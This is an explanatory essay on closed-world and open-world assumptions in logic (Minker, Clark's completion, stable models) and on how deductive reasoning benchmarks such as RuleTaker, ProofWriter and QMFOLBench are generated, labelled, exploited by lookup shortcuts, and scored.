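
Even in a Horn database, negative clauses are useful for catching mistakes. Gallaire, Minker and Nicolas, in *Logic and Databases* (1984), treat them as integrity constraints, conditions that the data must meet. In one of their examples, nobody can be both the father and the mother of the same person. If the database records Jack as Sally's father, it should reject an entry that makes Jack her mother. A labelling script that discards negative clauses before checking them would accept both entries.

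### Minker's repair for "or"

In 1982 the computer scientist Jack Minker proposed a generalized closed-world assumption that handles statements containing "or". Under the definition in *Generalized Closed World Assumption is Π⁰₂-complete* (Chomicki and Subrahmanian, 1989), an atom counts as false only if it is true in no minimal model. A model is a way of making each atom true or false so that every given statement holds. A model is minimal if changing one or more of its true atoms to false never produces another model.

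Take the single statement "a or b", and suppose the test also asks about an atom c that the passage never mentions. Of the eight ways to assign true and false to the three atoms, six are models:

| True atoms | Minimal? |
|---|---|
| a | yes |
| b | yes |
| a, b | no |
| a, c | no |
| b, c | no |
| a, b, c | no |

Minker's assumption makes c false because c is true in neither minimal model. It doesn't make a or b false, because each is true in one of the models. Neither a nor b can be derived, so both need the label "unknown". A closed-world test that contains "or" can therefore need three labels.

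Minker also gave an equivalent definition in terms of proofs. Let K stand for an atom or several atoms joined by "or". An atom A counts as false if, whenever the database proves "A or K", it also proves K. Here the database proves "a or b" but doesn't prove b, so a doesn't count as false.

The result is always consistent for the rule sets that Chomicki and Subrahmanian consider, in which every clause has at least one positive conclusion. No more atoms can safely be made false, since any further negation would cause a contradiction or prove a positive statement that the database alone doesn't prove. In the example, making atom a false would prove b, which nothing in the passage supports.

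Minker's assumption negates only single atoms, so it leaves open whether a and b are both true. Suchenek and Sunderraman describe a stronger version that accepts every clause true in all minimal models, including "not both a and b". The two versions can give different counts. In another of their databases, S1 supplies P1, S2 supplies P2, S3 supplies P3, and S2 also supplies P1 or P3. The answer to "How many of the three parts does S2 supply?" is "two or three" under Minker's assumption and "two" under the stronger version. English "or" may or may not allow both, so a test with this question should say whether S2 could supply both P1 and P3.

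Chomicki and Subrahmanian proved that Minker's assumption is harder to compute than Reiter's when the rules can generate infinitely many terms. In a puzzle with a fixed list of atoms, a script can try every assignment of truth values, although 20 atoms give about a million assignments. Keeping "or" out of the facts and conclusions is usually simpler. An "or" in a condition does no harm, because "if someone is young or small, they are kind" splits into two Horn rules.

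### When a condition contains "not"

A rule can contain an "or" without using the word. Suchenek and Sunderraman adapt an example about two students, Brown and Smith, and two maths courses, C101 and C301. Brown takes C101, and Smith takes both. A student who does not take every listed maths course is a "non-major". Almost any reader would conclude that Brown is a non-major and Smith isn't.

In classical logic, the rule is equivalent to "for each student and each maths course, the student takes the course or is a non-major". Neither "Brown takes C301" nor "Brown is a non-major" can be derived, so Reiter's assumption makes both false, which contradicts the rule. Minker's assumption avoids the contradiction by leaving both unknown, but it no longer gives an answer about Brown.

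Negation as failure, which Keith Clark set out in *Negation as Failure* (1978), recovers the conclusion that Brown is a non-major. Every attempt to prove that Brown takes C301 fails, so the condition that Brown does not take C301 holds. (Keith Clark is not the Clark whose puzzles include Bob.)

The wording of a rule now matters in a way that it doesn't in classical logic. Suppose all we know is that Pat is Gary's parent, and consider two versions of a rule from Suchenek and Sunderraman:

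- A parent who is not the mother is the father.
- A parent who is not the father is the mother.

Both versions are classically equivalent to "a parent is the father or the mother". With negation as failure, the first makes Pat the father and the second makes Pat the mother, so a test-builder who swaps one for the other to vary the wording will reverse the answer key. Likewise, under the rule "every human who is not female is male", Raj and Radhika are both inferred to be male if the passage names them without giving their sex.

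The answer about Brown is sound if the enrolment table is complete. Neither answer about Pat has similar support unless the passage lists every mother or every father. A "not" in a condition treats a missing fact as false, so it needs the same justification as a "no" in the answer key.

### Clark's completion

Clark justified negation as failure by showing that it draws only negative conclusions that follow from a "completed" database. Completion turns "if" into "if and only if". Reiter, in *Circumscription Implies Predicate Completion (Sometimes)* (1982), illustrates this with two distinct blocks, A and B, neither of which is the table. A is on the table, and B is on A. These facts don't prove that nothing is on B. Completion adds that they are the only cases of one thing being on another:

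x is on y if and only if (x is A and y is the table) or (x is B and y is A).

For something to be on B, B would have to be the table or A. It is neither, so nothing is on B.

For rules, the procedure collects all the ways of reaching a conclusion, joins them with "or", and treats them as the only ways. In the puzzle about Bob, someone is kind if and only if they are young and round. No line in the puzzle states or implies that anyone is young, so nobody is young and Bob isn't kind.

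Reiter's closed-world assumption gives the same answers here, but it adds negated atoms to the database, whereas completion strengthens the rules. The two methods can disagree when rules are circular. Suppose the only rules about Ann and Ben are "Ann is Ben's friend if Ben is Ann's friend" and "Ben is Ann's friend if Ann is Ben's friend". Neither friendship can be derived, so Reiter's assumption makes both false. Completion turns these rules into "Ann is Ben's friend if and only if Ben is Ann's friend", which is true if both friendships hold or neither does, so it doesn't determine whether they are friends.

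A program that searches backwards from the question may never answer. Given a rule that friendship is mutual, it tries to prove that Ann is Ben's friend by proving that Ben is Ann's friend, which leads back to the first claim. Apt and Bol (1994), in *Logic Programming and Negation*, show the same problem with the one-line program "p if p", for which the search for p neither succeeds nor ends in failure. Negation as finite failure, the version that programs can carry out, treats a statement as false only if the search for it ends in failure. A labelling script can avoid the loop by starting from the facts and applying the rules until they produce nothing new.

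The methods also differ on "p if not q" when nothing else mentions either atom. In classical logic, this rule is equivalent to "p or q". Neither atom can be proved from it, so Reiter's assumption makes both false, which contradicts the rule. Under completion, q is false because no rule has it as a conclusion, so p is true.

### Working through the rules in layers

When a rule has "not" in its conditions, a program must finish working out the negated predicate before it can tell that an atom is missing. A graph of the rules shows whether the predicates can be worked out in a suitable order. An arrow runs from the predicate in each rule's conclusion to every predicate in its conditions, and the arrow is marked if the condition is negated. The rules are stratified if no loop contains a marked arrow. The predicates can then be arranged in layers, with each negated predicate in a lower layer than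 the conclusion that depends on it.

In the maths example, the lowest layer contains students, courses and enrolments, and the next contains non-majors. Suppose we add a third layer with the rule "a student who is not a non-major gets a maths tutor". A program that works upwards finds that Brown is a non-major, so only Smith gets a tutor. If the program applied the tutor rule first, it would not yet have found any non-majors and would give Brown a tutor too. That wrong label would remain unless the program removed it after finding that Brown is a non-major. Errors in rules have turned up even in RuleTaker, the published collection of puzzles like the one about Bob.

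As Apt and Bol explain, every stratified program has one standard model, and it is the same however one divides the predicates into layers. That model makes each atom either true or false, so it supplies one complete answer key.

Some unstratified rules also give a single answer key. Suppose zero is even, and any other whole number is even if the one before it is not. The predicate "even" depends on its own negation, so the check on predicates fails. But each number depends only on a smaller one, so the labels are even, not even, even, and so on. Apt and Bol call such programs locally stratified. A test-builder can check for local stratification by drawing the arrows between atoms instead of predicates.

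### Two answer keys, or none

The rules "Ann goes if Ben doesn't" and "Ben goes if Ann doesn't" each depend on the negation of the other's conclusion. A script that applies them in the order they appear will derive that Ann goes, which blocks the second rule. If the sentences come in the other order, it will derive that Ben goes instead, so shuffling the passage would change the answer key.

Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (1988), give a test that doesn't depend on the order of the rules:

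1. Guess which atoms are true.
2. Delete every rule with a condition "not X" where X is in the guess.
3. Delete the remaining "not" conditions, since the guess makes them true.
4. Derive everything that follows from what is left.

If the result is exactly the guess, it is a stable model. For the rules about Ann and Ben there are four guesses:

| Guess | Rules left | What follows | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
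| neither | p; q | p and q | no |
| p | p | p | yes |
| q | q | q | yes |
| p and q | none | nothing | no |

So the rules have two stable models, one in which only Ann goes and one in which only Ben goes. The rules treat the two atoms symmetrically, and Gelfond and Lifschitz say that there is hardly any reasonable way to pick one model. "Does Ann go?" therefore has no single yes-or-no answer. A test-builder could instead ask whether at least one of them goes, which is true in both models.

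The rule "p if not p" has no stable model, because neither possible guess matches what follows from it. If the guess leaves p out, the rule becomes "p", so p follows. If the guess includes p, the rule is deleted and nothing follows. Clark's completion of the rule, "p if and only if not p", is a contradiction. In classical logic, however, the original rule proves p, because p follows even from the assumption that p is false. A solver that treats "not" as classical negation will therefore mark p true, while one that uses negation as failure will find no answer key.

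One such sentence can leave a whole puzzle without a consistent answer key. Apt and Bol point out that adding "p if not p" to a stratified program that never mentions p removes every stable model, even though the other rules work as before. They also describe the well-founded semantics, a three-valued approach that avoids this by leaving p undefined and keeping the other labels. A test that also uses the open-world label "unknown" has to distinguish it from "undefined", because under the open-world assumption "p if not p" proves p.

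Adding a fact can give a program more than one stable model even when the rules stay the same. Gelfond and Lifschitz use a rule for two-person games in which a position is winning if it has a move to a position that is not winning. If the only move is from position 1 to position 2, position 1 is winning and position 2 is not. Adding a move from 2 back to 1 makes each position winning exactly when the other isn't, so there are two stable models. Unless the rules are stratified, checking a rule template once is therefore not enough when a generator fills it with different facts.

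Stable models also handle circular support better than completion does. For the rules "p if not q" and "q if q", completion allows two models, one where only p is true and one where only q is true. Only the first is a stable model, because q is supported only by itself.

### Closing some predicates and leaving others open

To write a local closed-world assumption into the rules themselves, we need negation as failure and explicit negation together. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, extended stable models to such programs. Write "not" for negation as failure and ¬ for explicit negation. The following rule then closes a single predicate:

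¬Member(x) if not Member(x)

Under the closing rule for membership, anyone who can't be shown to be a member is not a member. Suppose a passage about Ana, Ben and Cal lists a club's full membership as Ana and Ben, and mentions that Ana is allergic to nuts. The rule makes "Cal is a member" false. There is no such rule for allergies, so "Ben is allergic to nuts" is unknown.

It is safer to close a predicate defined by rules only if the conditions in those rules are closed too. Suppose members with a nut allergy get a separate meal. Ana gets one, but we don't know whether Ben does because we don't know whether he has the allergy. If the test-builder also closed the meal predicate, Ben's label would change from "unknown" to "false", which is over-closure.

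That leaves Cal's meal unknown as well, because the rule gives one way of getting a separate meal without excluding other ways. If only members can get one, the test-builder should add the rule ¬SeparateMeal(x) if ¬Member(x). Cal's label then becomes "false", and Ben's stays "unknown".

These programs don't require special software for explicit negation, because a simple preprocessor can eliminate it, as Gelfond and Lifschitz note. The preprocessor can treat "¬Member" as a separate predicate and reject any result that contains both it and "Member" for the same person. A closing rule contains "not", so the check for loops has to include it. If a passage also said that someone is a member if they are explicitly not a member, the two rules together would have no stable model for anyone missing from the list.

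### Names and lists of individuals

Even with one consistent set of labels, the answers to questions such as "who does not?" and "how many?" can be wrong. These questions also require the unique name assumption (different names refer to different individuals) and often domain closure (the listed individuals are the only ones).

In Gallaire and colleagues' example database, Jean and Paul are full professors, Andre is an associate professor and Pierre is an assistant professor. The expected answer to "Who is not a full professor?" is Andre and Pierre. Like "c and d" in the school example, this answer depends on both assumptions.

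Now turn this into two counting questions, and suppose the passage is complete in the sense of Clark's completion: someone is a full professor if and only if that person is Jean or Paul. The possible counts are:

| Further assumptions | Full professors | People who are not full professors |
|---|---|---|
| unique names and domain closure | 2 | 2 |
| unique names only | 2 | at least 2 |
| domain closure only | 1 or 2 | 0, 1 or 2 |
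| neither | 1 or 2 | any number, including 0 |

If Jean and Paul could be the same person, there may be only one full professor. If Andre is Jean and Pierre is Paul, everyone on the list is a full professor. This problem is common when a passage mentions "Dr Martin", "the dean" and "Claire", any two of whom might be the same person, though it seems unlikely with four first names.

The second column doesn't depend on domain closure, because the completed definition already rules out any full professor besides Jean and Paul. The third column does, since an unlisted lecturer would add to the number of people who are not full professors. If the answer key has "2" and the passage doesn't describe the list as complete, a grader using the key will mark the more careful answer "at least two" wrong.

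Gallaire and colleagues note that a question doesn't need domain closure if it restricts its own range. An example is "Which of these four people are not full professors?" This question still needs the unique-names assumption, which a test-builder can supply by stating that the four names refer to four different people.

*Relational Theories* explains that null values, the placeholders for individuals whose identity is unknown, are an exception to the unique name assumption. A null may refer to someone the database names elsewhere, and two nulls may refer to the same person. Suppose a complete visitor log contains "Jean", "Paul" and two illegible signatures. Even if Jean and Paul are different people, the number of visitors could be two, three or four, but a script that counts the rows will put "four" in the answer key.

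### A check for the test-builder

The checks are easiest in this order, because a fault in the rules can make the later labels meaningless.

1. Decide whether "not" in a condition means "can't be derived" or "is explicitly false", and use the same meaning in the passage, the instructions and the labelling program. Whether a model then follows that meaning is a separate question.
2. Look for facts and conclusions that contain "or". Rewrite them, or use Minker's assumption and allow the label "unknown".
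3. Mark which predicates are closed. Leave a derived predicate open if any of its conditions are open, and write separate rules for the cases where "no" is justified.
4. Draw the arrows between predicates, including those from the closing rules. If no loop contains a negated condition, compute the labels from the lowest layer up.
5. If there is such a loop, run the complete item, facts included, through a program that finds stable models, such as clingo. Keep the item only if there is exactly one.
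6. Check the derived atoms against every negative clause and every explicit negation. Reject the item if they conflict.
7. For questions with "who", "how many", "all" or "none", state which names refer to different individuals and whether the list is complete, or restrict the question to the people listed.
8. After changing any fact or rule, run the checks again before recomputing the labels.

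## Generating deductive tests and labelling them automatically

If a set of rules yields exactly one answer key, a program can generate a puzzle, work out the key and put everything into English, so nobody has to label questions by hand. Clark and colleagues used this method to build RuleTaker, the collection that contains the puzzle about Bob, and later tests have borrowed much of the method. A serious weakness is that a solver can get about half of RuleTaker's questions right without ever applying a rule, because they concern statements that the puzzle neither states nor implies.

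### How RuleTaker makes a puzzle

The program works through six steps:

1. It picks a few names and attributes from fixed lists, such as Anne, Bob, "kind" and "rough". In half of the puzzles the names are animals, and the lists also include relations such as "chases".
2. It writes between one and 16 random facts and up to nine random rules, each with one or two conditions and one conclusion. In half of the puzzles it also inserts "not", with a probability of 0.2 for each atom.
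3. It applies the rules until they produce nothing new, and records how it derived each atom. It discards puzzles that contradict themselves or aren't stratified.
4. It checks the depth of the derivations. A stated fact has depth 0, and an atom that needs a chain of three rules has depth 3. If no atom reaches the target depth, the program throws the puzzle away and starts again.
5. It chooses statements to ask about, some proved and some unproved.
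6. It turns everything into English with templates, so the same rule may come out as "If someone is young and round then they are kind" or "Young, round people are kind".

Clark and colleagues made five datasets of 100,000 questions each, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5.

### Half of the labels depend on missing facts

The five lines about Bob come from a longer puzzle, which the paper uses as its main example:

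- Alan is blue, rough and young.
- Bob is big and round.
- Charlie is big, blue and green.
- Dave is green and rough.
- Anyone big is rough.
- Anyone both young and round is kind.
- Anyone both big and round is blue.
- Anyone rough is green.

With four people and seven attributes there are 28 atoms. The puzzle states ten of them, and the rules add five more: Alan is green, Charlie is rough, and Bob is rough, green and blue. The other 13 can't be derived, so they are false under the closed-world assumption and unknown under the open-world assumption. They include two of the paper's sample questions, "Bob is kind" and "Dave is blue", which Clark and colleagues label false. Under the open-world assumption no atom is false, because no fact or rule in the puzzle implies that anyone lacks an attribute. Only a negated statement, such as "Bob is not green", can be false.

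For a puzzle of depth d, the program picks one proved atom at each depth from 0 to d, which gives d + 1 questions. It writes another d + 1 by negating proved atoms. It then writes 2(d + 1) questions about unproved atoms, adding "not" to half of them so that the labels are split evenly between true and false. The total is up to 4(d + 1) questions.

| What the question is about | Number | Example | Closed world | Open world |
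|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proved atom | d + 1 | Bob is green | true | true |
| The negation of a proved atom | d + 1 | Bob is not green | false | false |
| An unproved atom | d + 1 | Bob is kind | false | unknown |
| The negation of an unproved atom | d + 1 | Dave is not blue | true | unknown |

The labels in the last two rows come from the closed-world assumption alone. The program draws half of the unproved atoms from conclusions that some rule could have reached, such as "Bob is kind". Questions about the others, such as "Dave is young", are easier. No rule has "young" in its conclusion, so a solver can answer by checking the list of facts.

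### When "true" depends on a missing fact

In puzzles with "not" in their conditions, proved atoms can also depend on the closed-world assumption. In one of the paper's animal puzzles, the rabbit eats the bald eagle. Anyone who eats the bald eagle and does not eat the rabbit is furry, and anyone furry likes the cat. "The rabbit likes the cat" is labelled "true" in the answer key. The proof requires that the rabbit does not eat the rabbit, which is never stated in the puzzle. If "not" requires an explicit negation, the condition fails and the label becomes "unknown". Someone converting a closed-world test into an open-world one therefore has to rerun the whole derivation, because replacing some of the "false" labels with "unknown" would leave this "true" label unchanged.

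Clark and colleagues admit that their treatment of "not" can clash with intuition. Given only the sentence "If my car does not have gas then it is not working", a system that follows this treatment concludes that the car is not working, because it can't prove that the car has gas. Under the closed-world assumption, "My car is not working" would be true even without that sentence, because nothing would prove that the car is working.

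### ProofWriter's repairs

Tafjord and colleagues found three faults in the RuleTaker puzzles that contain "not". One was the redundancy in the car example. Some puzzles had negated facts, such as "Bob is not red", or rules with negated conclusions, and these add nothing in a closed-world puzzle.

Another fault involved rules such as "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy". If everyone the puzzle names is blue, this rule applies only if somebody else exists, and the facts don't settle that. Finally, a bug in the program that checked for stratification had let through a few puzzles with more than one possible answer key.

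Tafjord and colleagues generated new puzzles without these faults for ProofWriter's closed-world version. For the open-world version they kept negated facts and conclusions, which matter there, and read every "not" as an explicit negation. They then recomputed all the labels as true, false or unknown.

They trained Google's language model T5 on puzzles of up to depth 5. The version with 11 billion parameters answered 99.6% of the closed-world test questions correctly and 99.7% of the open-world ones. These results are dated, but they show that neither convention was hard to learn from tens of thousands of labelled examples. They provide little evidence about whether a model can tell which convention applies, because the training examples used the same convention as the test.

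### Fourteen out of 24 without using a rule

Consider a solver that looks for the statement in the list of facts, then for its opposite, and ignores every rule. If it finds neither, it follows the test's convention for missing facts. Here is how it does on a puzzle of depth 5 with no "not" in its facts or rules and the full 24 questions:

| Questions | Number | Right, closed world | Right, open world |
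|---|---|---|---|
| Stated atom | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Atom proved at depth 1 to 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Negation of a stated atom | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negation of an atom proved at depth 1 to 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Unproved atom | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Negation of an unproved atom | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 24 | 14 | 14 |

The solver scores 58%, and 12 of its 14 correct answers are on unproved statements. It fails all ten questions that need a rule. For a puzzle of depth d, it answers a fraction (d + 2) / (2(d + 1)) of the questions correctly, which is 75% at depth 1 and stays above 50% at every depth.

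Adding a third label doesn't fix this, even though it lowers the expected score from blind guessing to 33%. The lookup solver still gets 14, because it now answers "unknown" whenever its lookup fails, and "unknown" is the right answer to half of the questions. A solver that answers "unknown" to everything gets 12.

Clark and colleagues trained a model that behaved much like this solver. They trained a version of RoBERTa, another language model, only on depth-0 questions and tested it on questions of up to depth 5. It scored 53.5%. According to them, it had learned to treat everything as false unless the puzzle states it. BERT and ESIM, two other kinds of model trained on the same questions, also scored 53.5%, which suggests that they had learned the same shortcut.

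The figure is below 58% partly because real test sets don't match the table's proportions exactly. ProofWriter's depth-5 test has about 2,000 questions at each depth from 0 to 5 and 8,000 about unprovable statements, so the lookup solver would get about half of the 20,000 right.

The shortcut did much better on a hand-written set of rules about electrical circuits. On the most complicated version, which has 4,224 questions, the lookup-trained model scored 91.9% and the model trained on all depths scored 76.7%. According to Clark and colleagues, almost all the errors made by the models with deeper training were on conclusions whose conditions the circuit didn't meet, so the right label was "false". The lookup-trained model can't apply a rule, so the total scores alone are a misleading way to compare the two models.

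How a paper groups its results can hide or reveal the problem. RuleTaker also assigns a depth to unproved questions, based on how far the search for a proof gets before it fails, so its "depth 1" score mixes proved and unproved statements. The lookup-trained model scored 57.9% there, although it can't carry out even one inference. Tafjord and colleagues report unprovable questions in a separate row, which is better and takes no extra work.

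### Asking for more than a label

ProofWriter also requires a proof from the model, and gives credit only if the proof exactly matches a correct one. This reveals many right answers without sound reasoning behind them. When Tafjord and colleagues trained T5 on puzzles of up to depth 3 and tested it at depth 5, it gave the right answer to 72.9% of the closed-world questions and a correct proof for 27.4%. In the open-world version, the figures were 93.7% and 35.1%.

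For an unprovable statement, however, the expected proof is the word "None". In those rows the proof score is identical to the answer score, so checking the proof adds nothing. The lookup solver would still get 14 out of 24, since it can cite a stated fact for two questions and write "None" for the other 12 it gets right. The unprovable questions also raise the model's average proof score in the closed-world test, which was 88.9% overall but about 81% on provable questions alone.

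A solver can give a checkable justification for the claim that a statement can't be derived. For "Bob is kind", the justification can be a list of atoms that includes every stated fact, obeys every rule and leaves out "Bob is kind". The 15 atoms from the example puzzle form such a list. They describe a possible situation in which every sentence of the puzzle is true and Bob isn't kind, so there can be no proof that he is kind. To justify "unknown", the solver also needs a situation in which every sentence is true and Bob is kind. If the puzzle has no negation, the situation in which all 28 atoms are true is enough.

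Tafjord and colleagues tested something similar by asking models to list everything that follows from a puzzle. The lookup solver would score zero on the depth-5 puzzles, because each has at least five conclusions that can't be reached without the rules. A T5 model trained on puzzles of up to depth 3 had an F1 score of 94.5% on the closed-world puzzles of depth 5, but only 44.6% of its lists were completely right. A second model, which derived one conclusion at a time and added it to the puzzle until nothing new followed, got 93.9% of the lists completely right.

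An open-world test can also require the model to identify what would settle the question. In one ProofWriter task, the model must name a single fact, other than the statement itself, that would make an unproved statement true. For "Bob is kind" the answer is "Bob is young". "Dave is blue" has no answer, because it would take two more facts, that Dave is round and that he is big. About 30% of the questions in this task have no answer, so a model that always wrote "None" would score about 30%. The same model would score 100% on the unprovable questions in the proof task.

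### Pairing questions

A test-builder who wants to keep simple labels can ask each question about two versions of the puzzle, one of which lacks a sentence needed for the proof. For example, "Bob is green" depends on three sentences: Bob is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green. Removing any one of them changes the label from true to false in a closed-world test, or to unknown in an open-world test.

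Clark and colleagues ran a version of this experiment on 5,904 provable questions from puzzles without negation. They deleted one sentence at a time, which gave 113,978 edited puzzles. In 20,746 of these, the deleted sentence was essential, meaning that every proof used it. When the model had correctly answered "true" before an essential sentence was deleted, it changed its answer 81% of the time. When the deleted sentence was irrelevant, the model kept its answer more than 99% of the time. Accuracy over all the edited puzzles was 96.3%, which is much higher than 81% only because irrelevant deletions outnumbered essential ones by more than four to one.

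The pairs are most useful if the model gets credit only when both answers are right. Suppose each of the 12 proved questions in the earlier table is paired with a version of the puzzle that lacks an essential sentence. The lookup solver gets both answers right only for the two questions about stated facts, so its score drops from 58% to 17%. A solver that always answers "unknown" scores 0%. If the puzzle has "not" in its conditions, the labels need recomputing after each deletion, because removing a sentence can make a new atom derivable. Clark and colleagues left such puzzles out for this reason.

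### Harder rules

Even the questions that require rules may be easy. Richardson and Sabharwal (2022), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, translated RuleTaker's puzzles for Z3, a standard solver, and counted how often it had to guess a truth value and how often a guess led to a contradiction. Both numbers were zero for the typical puzzle, so Z3 could solve it by applying one rule after another.

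Rules drawn at random tend to make easy puzzles, so Richardson and Sabharwal controlled the ratio of rules to atoms. Random sets are nearly always consistent when they have few rules per atom and almost never when they have many. Near the ratio at which about half of the sets are consistent, the answer is hard to guess from how the puzzle looks. Two models trained on RuleTaker scored 97.5% and 98.7% on its own test but only 57.7% and 59.6% on RuleTaker-style problems near this ratio, where guessing gives 50%.

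Their problems ask whether a set of sentences can all be true together, which has a yes-or-no answer. The same check can supply three labels. Let Γ be the puzzle, assumed consistent, and S the statement in question:

- S is true if Γ and ¬S can't all hold.
- S is false if Γ and S can't all hold.
- S is unknown if Γ is consistent with S and also with ¬S.

A program can use this to generate difficult "unknown" items as well as difficult proofs. But a model that answers "unknown" whenever it fails to find a proof will still get the "unknown" items right, so tests with harder rules still need paired questions or balanced labels.

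### Puzzles that read more like prose

RuleTaker's templates produce stilted English, and researchers have since tried to build tests with more natural language. Simeng Han and colleagues released FOLIO in 2022, with puzzles written by people. According to *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the writers took facts and rules from Wikipedia by hand. The puzzles are varied and natural, but they contain typing and reasoning errors, and there are only about 1,000 training items.

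In one FOLIO puzzle, anyone who studies is a student, everyone either studies or teaches, and no young person teaches. Jerry doesn't teach, and the question is whether it is true that Jerry is not young. We can infer that Jerry studies and is a student, but nothing about Jerry's age, so the answer is "uncertain". The closed-world assumption can't be used here because the puzzle also mentions Rose without settling whether she studies or teaches. The assumption would make both false, contradicting the premise that everyone does one or the other.

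Qi and colleagues' own test, ProverQA, has 1,500 items. Its generator starts from the conclusion and works backwards. It sets the conclusion's truth value, picks a rule that could lead to it, uses the theorem prover Prover9 to compute the truth values that the rule's conditions need, and repeats the process for each condition. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then translates the formulas into English to suit a short background story.

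In mid-2026 Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QMFOL*, introduced a generator that gives the test-builder finer control. It builds a chain of rules of a chosen depth, then widens it by adding extra conditions with "and" or alternative conclusions with "or". Suppose students who pass an exam and take a final course may graduate, and everyone who may graduate has done an internship or a thesis. Ana passed the exam and took the course. From this one chain the method can make an item with each label:

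- *Ana has done an internship or a thesis.* True.
- *Ana has done neither.* False.
- *Ana has done an internship.* Unknown.

It also makes "unknown" items by reversing the direction of inference, for example stating that Ana did an internship and asking whether she passed the exam. Unlike RuleTaker's randomly chosen atoms, these statements are closely connected to the rules. A solver has to follow the chain to its end to see why they are unknown.

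The tests differ in their labels and in how they treat missing facts:

| Test | Labels | Who writes the English | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleTaker | true, false | templates | closed world |
| ProofWriter, closed | true, false | templates | closed world |
| ProofWriter, open | true, false, unknown | templates | open world |
| FOLIO | true, false, uncertain | people | open world |
| ProverQA | true, false, uncertain | language model | open world |
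| QMFOLBench | true, false, unknown | language model | open world |

Zheng and colleagues used their method to generate the benchmark QMFOLBench, and they define its labels by what the premises entail. ProverQA prompts the model to judge whether a statement is true, false or uncertain "based on the above information", but gives no rule for missing facts. The model has to infer how to treat them from the "uncertain" option, which is a strong hint.

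### When the English no longer matches the key

A prover guarantees that the labels match the formulas. If the English translation is wrong, the labels may not match the text the model reads. A mistake with "or", for example, can easily make an unknown statement appear true.

In one of ProverQA's published examples, a dog called Buster is "either obedient or playful, but not necessarily both", and he is also playful or loving. Other premises establish that he is obedient. The answer key labels "Buster is loving" as true, on the grounds that he is obedient, therefore not playful, and therefore loving. But "not necessarily both" ordinarily allows for both, so Buster may be playful as well as obedient, and the right answer is "uncertain".

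Another mistake is in an example that Qi and colleagues put in their prompts to show models how to answer. The premises imply that a woman called Paola has practical skills and therefore isn't skilled in mathematics. The premises also include the claim that she is "either skilled in mathematics or artistically inclined, but surprisingly, she is actually both", which contradicts this. The translating model seems to have turned an "or" that allows both into a claim that both are true.

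Zheng and colleagues guard against such errors by translating each item back. A language model turns the English into formulas again, and the prover Vampire computes a label from them. If this label differs from the original, the generator rewrites the item. The sentence about Buster would probably fail this check if translated faithfully. Two translation errors could still cancel out, so the team inspected 50 items by hand and found no mistakes, though that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

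The check can't detect meanings that the formulas leave out. One QMFOLBench item has the premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2 and the proposed conclusion that no natural number is a Mersenne number (one less than a power of 2). The conclusion is labelled "unknown". DeepSeek V3.2 answered "true", reasoning that Mersenne numbers are odd. Zheng and colleagues count this as a mistake caused by outside knowledge. Yet their instructions require the translating model to choose properties with independent meanings, and these two are not independent. The prover treats them as unrelated symbols. The label is defensible only if the test instructions tell models to ignore what the words mean outside the premises.

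With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek V3.2 answered 96.7% of the items about universities correctly but only 77.9% of those about mathematics, although both sets had the same logical structures.

### Scores by label

Models from 2024 made many errors on these tests. When Qi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, it scored 94.2% on ProverQA's easy items, which need one or two steps, and 50.0% on the hard ones, which need six to nine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95.2% and 56.4%. On ProofWriter, GPT-4o scored 67.3% and Claude 76.3%, well below T5's scores from years earlier, but T5 had been trained on thousands of puzzles of the same kind.

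By early 2026 the best models had almost solved a harder test. QMFOLBench has chains of up to 20 rules and as many as 20 irrelevant rules mixed in. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99.0% of its 2,880 items right and GPT-5.4, with its reasoning effort set to high, got 97.4%. The weaker results are more useful for seeing how the "unknown" label works. A third of the items have each label, and Zheng and colleagues report what the models answered in each group:

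| Model | True items right | False items right | False items answered "unknown" | Unknown items right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 99.3% | 0.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.4% | 93.9% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 99.1% | 90.3% | 4.5% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 67.5% | 30.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 77.1% | 11.9% | 87.7% | 92.0% |

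On the unknown items alone, GPT-5.4 without reasoning beat both DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only because it answered "unknown" to about two-thirds of all the questions. Only 45% of those "unknown" answers were correct, compared with 94% when the model used reasoning. A test-builder who reports accuracy on unknown items should therefore also report what share of the model's "unknown" answers were correct.

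False items are probably harder than true ones because the model has to derive the negation of the statement. If it doesn't find a derivation, it may conclude that there isn't one. In one item, the premises rule out any animal that builds nests, has webbed feet and lacks stripes. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning answered "unknown", on the mistaken grounds that the premises never exclude such an animal. Llama 3.1 8B made a simpler mistake of the same kind on FOLIO. The premises said that Robert Lewandowski had left Bayern Munich and that players who leave a team no longer play for it. Asked whether he plays for Bayern, the model answered "uncertain" because the text didn't say that he had joined another team.

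QMFOLBench's labels are balanced, so always answering "unknown" scores 33%, compared with 50% on the 24 questions in the earlier table. Balancing the labels is about the easiest improvement to make when generating puzzles by RuleTaker's method and labelling them under the open-world assumption, because the program only has to write fewer questions about unproved atoms.

Each irrelevant rule in QMFOLBench contains at least one new property, so that it can't change any label. Adding 20 of these rules cut the score of Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, from 76.7% to 50.4%. When Zheng and colleagues instead added filler text of about the same length, the score was 75.7%, so the extra length didn't cause the large drop.

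### Leaving the unknown items out

Some researchers avoid these difficulties by removing the third label. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MATP, a system that checks reasoning that language models write in ordinary prose. It translates each step into logic, uses Vampire to test whether the step follows from the premises, and then looks for a set of correct steps that together prove the answer. This can distinguish sound reasoning from faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. In one ProofWriter item, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both answered correctly, but GPT-3.5's reasoning included two unsupported steps and one that contradicted the premises.

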